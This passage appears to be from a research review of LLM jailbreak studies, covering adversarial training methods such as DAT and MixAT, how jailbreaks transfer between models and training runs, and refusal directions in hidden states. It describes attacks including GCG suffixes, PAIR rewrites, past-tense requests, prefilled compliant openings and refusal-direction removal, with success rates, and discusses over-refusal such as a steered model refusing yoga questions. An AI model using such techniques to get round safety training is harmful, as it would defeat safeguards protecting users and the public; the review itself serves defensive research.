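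Boreiko and colleagues adapted existing attacks to stay under the threshold and compared them on equal terms. The attacks succeeded less often against safety-trained models than earlier papers had reported. But attacks that search for a string token by token still did better than attacks in which a language model writes the prompt. The successful strings often used rare word pairs, including some found mainly in program code or on Reddit.

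This complicates the contrast between natural prompts and prompts tuned to one model, because a search program can tune a string to a single model using only word pairs that people write. Conversely, the filter rejects translated requests, presumably because their word pairs are rare in a mostly English corpus, even though these requests are natural language and several models have answered them. q̃(x) therefore combines two separate properties of a prompt, whether it looks natural and how many models it works on.

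Anyone can run the perplexity test, but it is cruder. It relies on a count of neighbouring pairs, so it doesn't measure whether a whole sentence makes sense or whether it is harmful. A past-tense request would pass easily, so a perplexity filter would not stop the kind of prompt that most concerns Hu and colleagues.

### Two errors in robust risk

Ideally, adversarial training would make a model's population robust risk as small as possible. Hu and colleagues define this risk as

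R_pop(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼q [ max over δ in Δ of L(p_θ(y | x + δ)) ]

Here δ is a change to the prompt, Δ is the set of changes allowed, and L is a loss that is high when the model does badly. The formula takes the worst change to each prompt and averages the resulting loss over all of language. A developer can only approximate both steps, by averaging over a finite training set and using a search program that isn't guaranteed to find the worst change.

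The result can therefore go wrong in two ways. The training set may cover language poorly, which Hu and colleagues call the data distribution approximation error, or the search around each example may miss the most damaging change, which is the adversarial optimisation error. If the training set contains only present-tense requests in English, a better search for damaging character strings may not teach the model to handle requests in the past tense.

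Most earlier methods concentrated on searching for attack strings. Training R2D2, a model with 7 billion parameters, against GCG strings took more than 100 hours of processor time. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues introduced a faster method, continuous adversarial training, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. A model first turns each token into a vector, called an embedding. Continuous training alters these vectors directly to make a harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to refuse anyway. The altered vectors usually don't correspond to real words, but computing them takes far less time than trying out strings of characters.

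Latent adversarial training does the same thing by altering the model's hidden representations. Circuit breakers, which Ren and colleagues used against multi-turn attacks, instead train the model to redirect representations that would lead to harmful output.

*MixAT* (2025) combines the search with wider coverage by starting from persuasive paraphrases of harmful requests, written in ordinary language, and applying continuous perturbations to their embeddings. Its results for Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, show what each part contributes. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of the seven attacks tested worked.

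| Training for Zephyr 7B | Persuasive paraphrases | GCG strings | Any of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% |
| GCG strings (R2D2) | 65.0% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Perturbed embeddings only | 25.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| Paraphrases and perturbed embeddings, separately | 2.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% |
| Perturbed embeddings of paraphrases (MixAT) | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |

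R2D2 resisted the strings it had trained on but answered most of the paraphrases, while the model trained on paraphrases resisted those but was vulnerable to the strings. Combining the two kinds of training worked much better than either alone. The rates differ by multiples of 2.5 percentage points, which suggests a test of about 40 requests, but the differences between the single methods and the combinations are too large to be noise. These results support the idea of two separate errors, which the group that ran the test was not trying to prove.

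### Distributional adversarial training

Hu and colleagues' method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), aims to widen coverage much further than a set of paraphrases can. Its training objective has three parts.

The method starts with harmful responses and works backwards to prompts. An ordinary chat model writes from left to right, so it is poorly suited to finding the prompt that came before a given response. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so it can take a fixed harmful response y and generate many prompts x that might have led to it. This approximates sampling from q(x | y), the distribution of prompts that precede that response in natural language.

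The next part applies continuous adversarial training to each sampled prompt. The training program looks for a perturbation δ of the embeddings that makes the following loss as large as possible, and then adjusts the model to make it smaller:

L_adv = log p_θ(y | x + δ) − log p_θ(y_refusal | x + δ)

The loss falls when the harmful response becomes less likely or the refusal becomes more likely.

A model trained on this alone could end up refusing everything, or producing nonsense. The objective therefore includes a term, L_KL, that measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary conversations have moved from those of the original model. The full objective is

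L_DAT = E [ max over δ of L_adv(x + δ, y, y_refusal) ] + λ L_KL

where the average runs over the harmful responses and the prompts sampled for them, and λ sets how strongly to preserve ordinary behaviour.

In the main experiments, the diffusion model generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful requests. Hu and colleagues tried every prompt on the model they planned to train and kept the 16 per request that drew the most harmful replies.

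They also limited the number of search steps but put no effective limit on the size of the perturbation. This makes the two errors harder to tell apart. With unlimited perturbations and a perfect search, the program could turn any prompt into the embeddings of any other prompt of the same length, so the starting point would hardly matter. It matters in practice because a search of 20 or 40 steps doesn't explore everything. The apparent improvement in coverage of language may therefore partly be making up for a limited search.

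### The bound and its assumption

Hu and colleagues prove that training on the diffusion model's prompts can stand in for training on real ones. Let R_diff be the robust risk when the prompts come from the diffusion model. Then

|R_pop(θ) − R_diff(θ)| ≤ 2Mε

where M is a limit on the size of the loss. The number ε limits the total variation distance between the real distribution of prompts and the diffusion model's, averaged over harmful responses. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

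The proof is short and correct, but it gives little assurance about a trained model. If the loss always lies between −M and M, two averages of it can't differ by more than 2M, so the bound is informative only when ε is well below 1. Hu and colleagues assume a value of ε and do not estimate it. For distributions over whole passages, ε could be close to 1, because small differences in the probability of each word accumulate.

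The training data also don't match the theorem, which concerns prompts drawn at random from the diffusion model. The experiments used the 16 most effective of each 1,000. Robust risk is an average over natural prompts, but an attacker can choose an unusual one, so a model could have a low average risk and still have rare prompts that reliably break it.

### Results on two models

Hu and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 harmful requests from a different benchmark, JailbreakBench, using five attacks. In PAIR, an attacking model keeps rewriting the request in response to the replies. "Random variation" is Best-of-N with 1,000 variations per request, and "plain request" sends the unchanged request 1,000 times. "Sampled prompts" come from the diffusion method. StrongREJECT was the judge, and any score above 0.5 counted as a success.

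| Model and defence | GCG | PAIR | Random variation | Plain request | Sampled prompts | Any attack | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B**, none | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 0.660 |
| Continuous training | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 0.464 |
| Latent training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 0.444 |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 0.672 |
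| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 0.456 |
| Sampled prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 0.536 |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 0.464 |
| **Qwen2.5 14B**, none | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% | 0.748 |
| Continuous training | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% | 0.544 |
| MixAT with GCG | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 0.388 |
| DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% | 0.464 |

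On Llama 3 8B, at least one attack succeeded on 36% of requests after DAT, compared with 77% to 94% after the earlier defences. On Qwen2.5 14B, the figure was 18%, compared with 75% and 93%.

The two errors are easiest to see when the model is trained on sampled prompts without perturbing them. This cut the success of the sampled-prompt attack to 23%, but random variation still worked on 88% of requests. Continuous training on the original requests cut the success of random variation to zero, but sampled prompts still worked on 88%. Only the combination of the two methods held up against both attacks, much as it had for Zephyr.

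Coverage also improved with more different sampled prompts per request. When Hu and colleagues increased the number from 1 to 16, the success rate of the sampled-prompt attack on Llama 3 8B fell from 54% to 22%. The XSTest score stayed at around 0.4 throughout.

### The cost in refused questions

On XSTest, a test of over-refusal, DAT lowered Llama 3 8B's compliance score from 0.660 to 0.464. Ordinary continuous training lowered it to the same figure, and latent training and MixAT lowered it slightly further, so the sampled prompts caused no extra over-refusal on this model. They seem to have caused some on Qwen2.5 14B, where the score fell from 0.748 to 0.464 with DAT and to 0.544 with continuous training. Circuit breakers did not lower the score, but their training data included XSTest, so this is little evidence that they avoid over-refusal.

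General knowledge scores fell less. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, barely changed, while Qwen lost about four and a half points on an easy science test.

XSTest scores aren't comparable across papers. *MixAT* reports 98.0% for the untrained Llama 3 8B, while Hu and colleagues report 0.660, so the two groups must have scored the test differently. The drops in score within each paper are still informative. In the *MixAT* experiments, training on perturbed embeddings alone cut Zephyr's score from 98.8% to 50.0%, while training on paraphrases alone left it at 94.0%. The perturbations appear to cause most of the over-refusal, perhaps because altered embeddings no longer have a particular meaning and the model learns to refuse whatever is near them.

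Hu and colleagues also varied the settings to measure the trade-off between robustness and compliance, and DAT did better than the alternatives at every level they tried. But when its compliance is close to the original model's, they describe DAT as about as robust as previous adversarial training. That level of robustness is low, since the earlier adversarial training methods in the main experiment protected Llama against sampled prompts on only 6% to 23% of requests.

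### A test that resembles the training

The figure of 36% depends heavily on one attack. For every earlier adversarial training method on Llama, the rate at which at least one of the five attacks succeeds equals the rate for sampled prompts alone, so the other four attacks did not raise it. The sampled-prompt attack uses the same diffusion method that produced DAT's training data. The requests came from a different benchmark, but DAT had been trained on this style of prompt and the other methods had not.

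The ranking changes without that attack, which came from DAT's own training method. On the other four attacks, DAT was no better than MixAT and may have been slightly worse. All the rates were measured on the same 100 requests, so the share broken by at least one of these four attacks must lie between the highest single rate and the sum of the four. For Llama, that range is 8% to 18% with DAT and 4% to 10% with the version of MixAT that includes GCG. For Qwen, it is 5% to 8% with DAT and 5% to 7% with that version of MixAT.

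The result is still useful, because the earlier defences did fail against sampled prompts, which an attacker could use. But the experiment mainly shows that training on one kind of prompt protects against that kind, which the past-tense repair of GPT-3.5 Turbo had already shown on a smaller scale. Testing the larger claim that sampling from natural language closes gaps nobody thought to list requires natural attacks from another source.

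Past-tense and translated requests motivate the paper, but the main results include neither. DAT might well help with both if the diffusion model sometimes writes prompts in the past tense or in other languages, but Hu and colleagues do not report how often it does. All the training prompts came from that one model, so any form it rarely writes would remain poorly covered.

*MixAT* had a similar problem. It claimed that the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded was below 20%, but Hu and colleagues then measured 77% and 75% on its released models by adding an attack that its test suite lacked. A worst-case rate, including the 36% for DAT, covers only the attacks that someone tried.

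### Whether naturalness is what helps

Hu and colleagues attribute MixAT's failure to its reliance on model-specific attacks such as GCG. The version they tested included GCG strings, but it relied mainly on persuasive paraphrases in plain language, which should count as data-specific. A more likely explanation is that MixAT's paraphrases follow a limited set of persuasion strategies, whereas the diffusion model's prompts vary much more. On a similarity score like the one Addepalli and colleagues used, the diffusion model's prompts had an average pairwise similarity of 0.178, the lowest of the methods that Hu and colleagues compared.

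Their main evidence that naturalness matters is an experiment on the choice of training prompts. One model trained on the 16 sampled prompts per request that made the harmful response most likely, and another on the 16 that made it least likely. At equal levels of compliance, the likely prompts gave 78% robustness against the sampled-prompt attack and the unlikely ones 39%. Even a single likely prompt per request gave 46%. (The 78% matches the success rate of 22% in the experiment on quantity, but the main results give 32% for what the paper describes as the same selection. Adjusting for compliance may account for the difference.)

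However, Hu and colleagues judged how "likely" a prompt was by how readily the model under attack gave the harmful response to it, and didn't measure how common the prompts were in natural language. The experiment therefore compares effective prompts with ineffective ones, all generated by the same diffusion model. Adversarial training needs examples on which the model fails, so the model predictably learned less from the ineffective prompts. Showing that naturalness helps would require comparing natural and unnatural prompts that are equally effective against the model.

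*CHASE* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of where the training attacks come from. It compares two training runs with the same starting model and settings, one using rewrites from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning and the other using rewrites saved from PAIR. Training on PAIR's rewrites protected well against PAIR but much less against differently constructed attacks. It reduced attack success by 28.6% on average, compared with 43.2% for training on the learned attacker's rewrites. PAIR writes fluent English, so natural wording alone was not enough for broad protection. The range of attacks in the training data probably matters more, although the comparison doesn't rule out that the learned attacker's prompts were stronger.

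### After the opening words

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) argue in *Adversarial Self-Distillation* that DAT improves the choice of prompts but trains the model on only a few of the possible replies to each one. DAT's training objective makes a standard refusal more likely and a particular harmful reply less likely. If the model begins to comply with different wording, the objective does not directly affect how it continues.

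They tested this on the DAT version of Qwen2.5 14B by supplying the first few words of a compliant answer and letting the model continue, which made it much less likely to refuse or change the subject. They describe the difference with a recovery probability, r_θ(x, w), the chance that the model ends up refusing the request x after it has written w. This probability can be near 1 before the model has written anything and near 0 after a compliant opening. An ordinary jailbreak test would hardly detect the weakness, because the model chooses its own first words.

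Akhondzadeh and colleagues also prove that two models can have the same training loss even though one always recovers from a given compliant opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's predictions at different points in a text can vary independently. In a real network, these predictions depend on shared parameters, so training on one reply affects others. The theorem establishes only that the training objective alone doesn't determine whether a model recovers.

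Their alternative uses a frozen copy of the model as a teacher. The copy receives the plain harmful request, which it normally refuses, while the model in training receives the disguised version and writes a reply. If a judge finds the reply harmful, training moves the model's prediction at each token towards the copy's prediction at the same point in the reply. The model therefore learns from errors in its own replies, including replies that have already started to comply. Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that, on two base models, the best attack on each request succeeds less often than it does against models trained with DAT, though some over-refusal remains. The method extends refusals further into each reply, but the disguised requests still come from a chosen collection of attacks, so they aren't guaranteed to cover natural language.

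## Which jailbreaks different models share

If data-specific prompts work on many models, as Hu and colleagues expect, researchers can learn about the cause of a weakness by checking which other models have it. A jailbreak that works on models from several developers probably exploits something the models share, perhaps their pretraining text, the way they represent requests, or gaps in their safety data. If a jailbreak works on one model but fails on a closely related one, it is more likely to exploit an accident of training.

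Both inferences can be wrong. Some prompts transfer only because they are strong enough to jailbreak almost any model, and others fail to transfer because the second model can't read them. Released models also differ in many ways at once, so comparing a Llama model with a Qwen model won't show which difference explains the result.

### Similar models and shared jailbreaks

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 openly released models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 inputs, and sampled ten responses to each input from every model. A judge model following the StrongREJECT instructions scored each response from 0 to 1. For each input, they took the average of the ten scores as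 the jailbreak's strength on that model and the highest score as its success.

They also needed a measure of similarity for models whose hidden representations have different lengths. They gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded the representation of the last token about 80% of the way through the layers. For each instruction, they listed the 100 others with the nearest representations. Two models are similar if these lists agree:

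similarity = (neighbour links present in both models) / (neighbour links present in either model)

The result is 1 if every prompt has the same neighbours in both models and 0 if no prompt has any neighbours in common. It depends only on which prompts lie close together, so rotating or rescaling one model's vectors doesn't change it.

Angell and colleagues then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicts its success on another. They measured this with AUROC. Given a random jailbreak that succeeds on the second model and a random one that fails, AUROC is the probability that the successful one was stronger on the first model. Guessing would score 0.5. The researchers averaged the two directions for each pair of models, so the 20 models gave 190 comparisons rather than 380.

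Jailbreak strength predicted success well for every pair of highly similar models and for some dissimilar pairs, so similarity seems to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary. The relationship between similarity and transfer was closer to a straight line among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llamas. The researchers also chose the layer depth that best predicted transfer, which probably inflates the correlation a little. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose and said that similarity might be a proxy for something else.

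### Making one model resemble another

To test whether similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer, Angell and colleagues made pairs of models more alike and checked whether transfer increased. They used distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's answers, in this case to 52,000 harmless instructions. Because further training can erode refusals, they also trained each student on 5,120 of its own refusals of harmful requests, generated before distillation. The training data therefore included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

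In each of the three pairs, the teacher and student came from different model families. Llama 3.1 8B was the teacher for Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 7B for Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 27B for Qwen2.5 14B. Distillation raised the similarity between student and teacher from 0.28 to 0.42 in the largest pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the others. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then succeeded more often on the teacher, in all three pairs and at every strength threshold tested. The gain was marginal in the two smaller pairs and greater in the largest. GCG strings tuned to a distilled student also transferred better than those tuned to the original student.

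Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks succeed because of a more fundamental flaw in how models represent text in context, not merely because safety training fails on inputs outside its training distribution. They recommend classifiers separate from the model as a defence. This is close to the concept-flaw explanation, but they don't say what the flaw is. An experiment that measures similarity on harmless prompts also can't show whether a model represents harm wrongly.

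Angell, Brinkmann and He wrote in 2025 that the added similarity causally improved transfer. In the abstract of the conference version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), they write only that raising similarity "systematically increases" transfer. The weaker wording fits the experiment better, because distillation changes other things about a student besides its similarity to the teacher.

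### What else could produce the pattern

Shared training data could explain much of the correlation across the 20 models. Pairs within a family were more similar, and Angell acknowledged that models in the same family may have learned from the same data or from one another. They may also have had similar safety data, and successive releases such as Gemma and Gemma 1.1 may come from the same pretraining run. This explanation applies less to the distillation pairs because the two models in each pair came from different families.

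At the talk, a listener objected to measuring similarity on harmless prompts, because a Llama model just before refusal training and the same model just after would represent most prompts almost identically but refuse very differently. Angell accepted that such counterexamples were possible. No such pair appeared in the study, perhaps because all 20 models had been through safety training. Shared representations therefore can't guarantee shared failures unless the safety training is also alike in some respect.

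The distillation result also depends on how the researchers measured transfer. They took the jailbreaks that were strong on the student and averaged their success on the teacher. Distillation changes which jailbreaks are on that list, so transfer can rise because prompts that never worked on the teacher stop working on the student. For example, one well-known role-play template was very strong on Qwen2.5 7B and weak on Llama 3.1 8B, and after distillation from Llama the Qwen model mostly refused it. The template accounts for only 313 of the 10,329 inputs, so it can't explain the whole rise, but it shows that transfer can rise without the student acquiring the teacher's weaknesses.

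Another listener suggested that the student's improved resistance could be a side effect of fine-tuning, regardless of the teacher. Angell replied that the evidence might not be enough to distinguish this from a trait learned from the teacher. A direct control would be to train the same student on an unrelated model's harmless answers. If similarity to the original teacher matters, transfer to that teacher should then rise less.

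In the conference version, role-play jailbreaks transferred far more often than cipher jailbreaks. Angell and colleagues think this is because jailbreaks in natural language exploit what models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of one model. A simpler explanation is that some of the smaller models could not decode the ciphers, just as GPT-3.5 Turbo often could not decode Base64. A cipher might exploit the same coverage gap in every model and still work only on models that can decode it.

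### Attacks on text and attacks on internal vectors

Models can also share a weakness without sharing representations, according to a short proof by Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Suppose a network turns an input x into a vector φ(x) and outputs a weighted sum of its entries:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Two networks can compute the same function with different internal vectors. Suppose the first outputs w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal vector for input x and w is its weight vector. The second has internal vectors Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix, so its output is also w · φ(x). If an attacker changes the input, both outputs change by the same amount, so the attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds the same vector δ to each network's internal vector, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ),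 and these usually differ.

If Q is a random rotation and δ is the change of its size that most damages the first network, then the effect of δ on the second network, divided by its effect on the first, averages zero. The standard deviation of this ratio is 1/√H, where H is the length of the vector. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters commonly use vectors with 4,096 entries, which makes the standard deviation about 1.6%.

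Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in language models. They optimised 80 vectors to go in front of a request and tested them on other models with representations of the same length. The vectors jailbroke the model they were optimised on but mostly had no effect on the others. Strings of ordinary tokens transferred better. They optimised these strings against two of 16 vision-language models at a time and tested them on the other 14. Success on those ranged from 0 to 100%, and there was some sign that strings transferred better to models built on the same language model. A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, treats image jailbreaks as attacks on internal vectors, because each model has its own component for turning images into vectors. Those attacks transfer only if the models' internal geometries line up.

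The proof matters for the claim about shared representations because text attacks will transfer between any two models that respond to text in the same way, whatever their internal vectors look like. If Q stretches some directions, it can change the nearest neighbours and lower the measured similarity while every text attack still transfers. This may be why Angell and colleagues found pairs of models with dissimilar representations but strong transfer. Distillation trains the student to produce the teacher's answers, which makes both the models' behaviour and their representations more alike, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two raised transfer. Behaviour may at least be enough to predict susceptibility. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes a method that predicts it from how alike models behave, applied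 to 79 models from 24 providers.

Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than in the other, which a symmetric measure of similarity can't explain. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 GCG strings on each of four models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. Strings from Llama 3.2 1B transferred better to Qwen2.5 3B than strings from Qwen did to Llama. Llama was harder to jailbreak, so a string that can overcome its refusals is probably just a stronger attack.

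Ball and colleagues also tested whether a string made for one request worked on others. Similarity in meaning between the two requests explained at most 4.8% of the variation in whether it did. The strength of the model's internal refusal signal for the new request and how much the string reduced that signal both mattered more. Some strings failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Even GCG strings transfer between models to some extent, so being model-specific must be a matter of degree.

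### Training the same model again

Developers usually release only one pretraining run of a model, so comparisons between released models can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects using DataDecide, a public collection of models with several runs on the same data. They used models with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 25 data recipes with three runs per recipe. A recipe is a source dataset plus the choices made in filtering, deduplicating and mixing it. The three runs had different seeds, which set a model's initial weights and the order in which it sees the data.

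Chang and colleagues gave every model the same safety training in two separate runs, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 prompts that wrap a harmful request in a jailbreak. For each prompt, they measured the share of coherent responses that were not refusals. This measure is looser than an attack success rate because it also counts useless answers.

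Two models break on the same prompts to the extent that these rates correlate. Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of each rate, and the noise would pull the correlation down even between identical models. Chang and colleagues corrected for it with a standard formula:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here r is the raw correlation, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two models' rates, estimated by comparing one half of each model's responses with the other half.

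| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Second model's non-refusal rate on the first model's weakest prompts, relative to the first | Prompts that reliably break the first model and also the second | Leads of 10 to 20 points between templates that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% | 25.3% |
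| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% | 26.6% |

The "weakest prompts" are the 10% of prompts that the first model refuses least often. A prompt "reliably" breaks a model if the model refuses it at most 10% of the time.

A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. So most of the difference between models trained on different data also appears between two runs on the same data.

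Pretraining runs differ even with the same seed. Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice with the same initial weights and data order, but on their own hardware and software. The two resulting models and the original correlated with one another at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on that recipe and 0.985 for models from a single run. Graphics processors don't always do calculations in the same order, and tiny rounding differences can grow over a long training run. The change of hardware and software had no detectable effect of its own. In separate runs, sharing only the initial weights or only the data order also had no detectable effect.

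The prompts that break a model are distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. For each of 75 runs, Chang and colleagues took one safety-trained model and looked for its closest match among the other safety-trained copies. They found the right run every time, and 98% of the time when they used just 50 randomly chosen prompts. They were less successful at identifying the data recipe of a run they had held back, getting 24 of 50 models right, compared with about two expected from guessing.

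### How much carries over

Squaring the correlation between two models' rates gives the share of the variation in one model's rates that the other's account for. This share is about 97% for models from the same run, 66% for a new run on the same data and 61% for different data. These figures can make the runs seem more different than they are, because the prompts that most often break one model also break a model from another run on the same data about 93% as often. An attacker who had collected good jailbreaks on one run would therefore lose little by using them on the next.

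Knowing which attack works best on one run is much less useful. Some of the prompts came from 91 reusable templates. The best template on one model was also the best on another in 67% of pairs when only the order of the safety-training examples differed, but in only 27% when the models came from different pretraining runs. Each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, so part of the disagreement is noise, as the 67% agreement within a pretraining run suggests. But a new pretraining run on the same data reversed 8.9% of the leads of more than 20 percentage points, compared with 0.05% when the pretraining run stayed the same. A benchmark that tests attacks on one run therefore produces a ranking that is partly specific to that run.

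Much of the similarity between runs comes from templates that work well on every model and requests that are harder for every model to refuse. Chang and colleagues estimated both effects for each model and subtracted them, leaving only the effect of pairing a particular template with a particular request. The gap between same-run and new-run correlations then widened from 0.210 to 0.525. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the new-run correlation was at most about 0.475. Across two runs on the same data, mostly the same templates and requests are dangerous, but the dangerous combinations overlap much less.

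This partly supports the idea of data-specific prompts. If some prompts tend to precede harmful text in natural language as a whole, we would expect them to have this kind of general strength. The small effect of changing the recipe doesn't count against the idea, because recipes may differ only in how they filter or mix the same sources, so models with different recipes may have been trained on much of the same text. The support is only partial because a model learns more than the statistics of its corpus, and the part that depends on the training run is large enough to matter.

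The results are harder to reconcile with a simple version of the coverage explanation, in which the forms of request missing from the safety data alone decide which jailbreaks work. All 150 models had the same safety data, so they should have broken on nearly the same prompts, whatever their pretraining run. The missing forms may explain why jailbreaks work at all, but whether refusals extend to a particular missing form depends partly on the pretrained model.

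The data do have a large effect on how often jailbreaks succeed. The recipe explained 49% of the variance in overall vulnerability (95% interval 12% to 70%), the pretraining run within a recipe 32%, and the order of the safety-training examples 19%. This is compatible with the correlations, which ignore overall vulnerability. A recipe can make a model refuse less often overall without changing which prompts it is most vulnerable to. Testing one model per recipe is a poor way to compare data, since it put two recipes in the wrong order in 23.4% of comparisons.

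### What small models and common safety data leave open

The models in this experiment refused far less reliably than current commercial systems. The judge's labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%, but Chang and colleagues lowered the estimate to 27.8% after an audit showed that the judge had missed many refusals. Such errors could inflate agreement wherever models give near-identical responses, so two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, without seeing the judge's labels. The gap between same-run and new-run pairs was 0.203 with the judge's labels and 0.156 with the researchers' labels. The interval for the 0.156 gap is 0.036 to 0.294, so the gap seems real, but its size is uncertain.

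Angell and colleagues cite the hypothesis that models converge on similar representations, and the closer relationship among their largest models fits that idea. If convergence increases with size, two runs of a 70-billion-parameter model might share more of their jailbreaks than two runs of a smaller one. Chang and colleagues tested smaller sizes on one recipe. The correlation between runs was 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at 1 billion, a change too small and uneven to extrapolate from. Repeating the experiment at a larger size would take a lot of processor time. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 processor hours.

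The correlation of 0.779 between models with different pretraining data might reflect shared language, or it might arise because all the models learned to refuse from the same examples. Chang and colleagues repeated the safety training on one recipe with other public data, and the gap between same-run and new-run pairs hardly changed, at 0.178 compared with 0.175. But the models in each comparison still had the same safety data as each other. One could test how much the coverage of the safety data matters by comparing copies of a single pretrained model that had learned to refuse from different examples. If very different prompts jailbroke the copies, the safety data would explain much of what the 150 models had in common.

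The same models could also provide a better test of the claim about representations. In the study by Angell and colleagues, similarity was confounded with family, training data and size. Two runs of the same recipe match on all three. Chang and colleagues have released the weights and the judge's labels, so anyone can measure the nearest-neighbour similarity of each pair of runs and check whether more similar pairs share more jailbreaks. If they don't, the similarity on harmless prompts in the earlier study was probably a proxy for common origin.

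## What models represent as harmful, and whether refusal follows it

Angell and colleagues compared models only on harmless prompts. Other researchers have looked for a representation of harmfulness in models' hidden states. This can show whether a jailbreak stops the model from representing a request as harmful or only stops that representation from triggering a refusal.

### Reading a concept and testing whether it matters

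The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden representations of prompts labelled harmful or harmless. Each representation is a vector, and the probe learns a weight for each entry. For a new prompt, it multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the results and predicts "harmful" if the total exceeds a threshold. If the probe is accurate on prompts outside its training set, the vectors must contain some information that correlates with harm.

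Many studies use a simpler method still, the difference of means:

d = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ h(zⱼ)

Here h gives the hidden representation at a chosen layer and token, x₁ to xₙ are harmful requests, and z₁ to zₘ are harmless ones. The direction d runs from the average representation of the harmless requests to that of the harmful ones.

Real vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model encodes two harmful requests as (4, 7) and (6, 5) and two harmless ones as (1, 3) and (3, 1). The means are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and the difference between them is d = (3, 4). Dividing d by its length, 5, gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). A new request at (4, 5) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 along this direction. The harmful mean scores 7.8 and the harmless mean 2.8, so the new request is closer to the harmful side.

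A high score doesn't show that the model uses the direction. The harmful requests may also have been shorter than the harmless ones, or more often phrased as commands, in which case d would include those differences too. To test whether the direction affects the model's behavior, researchers use steering, which means changing the vector partway through the computation and letting the rest of the model run as usual. In the example, adding d to the harmless request at (1, 3) moves it to (4, 7), where one of the harmful requests was. Subtracting 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) from the new request leaves (0.16, −0.12), which scores zero. If the model starts to refuse after an addition, or stops refusing after a subtraction, the direction has some influence on refusal.

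Steering can produce vectors unlike those of any real prompt, so a change that triggers refusal may not be the one that normally triggers it.

### One refusal direction, then several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model would not list the health benefits of yoga because the poses could be dangerous.

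They also examined how an adversarial string found by automated search affected one small model, Qwen 1.8B. Harmful requests scored high on the refusal direction, both alone and with a random string of the same length attached. With the adversarial string attached, they scored about as low as harmless requests. The parts of the model that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the string.

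Arditi and colleagues chose the direction for its effect on refusal, which left open what it represents. They warned that it might stand for something like "harm" or "danger". In that case, removing it would make the model treat a dangerous request as safe. If the direction stood only for refusal, the model could still represent the danger but answer anyway.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares two places in the prompt. Chat software adds a few marker tokens after the user's text, before the model's reply. The researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's text and a refusal direction at the last marker. On Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1, so the directions were nearly at right angles. Removing the markers also lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on plain harmful requests from 96% to 58.9%.

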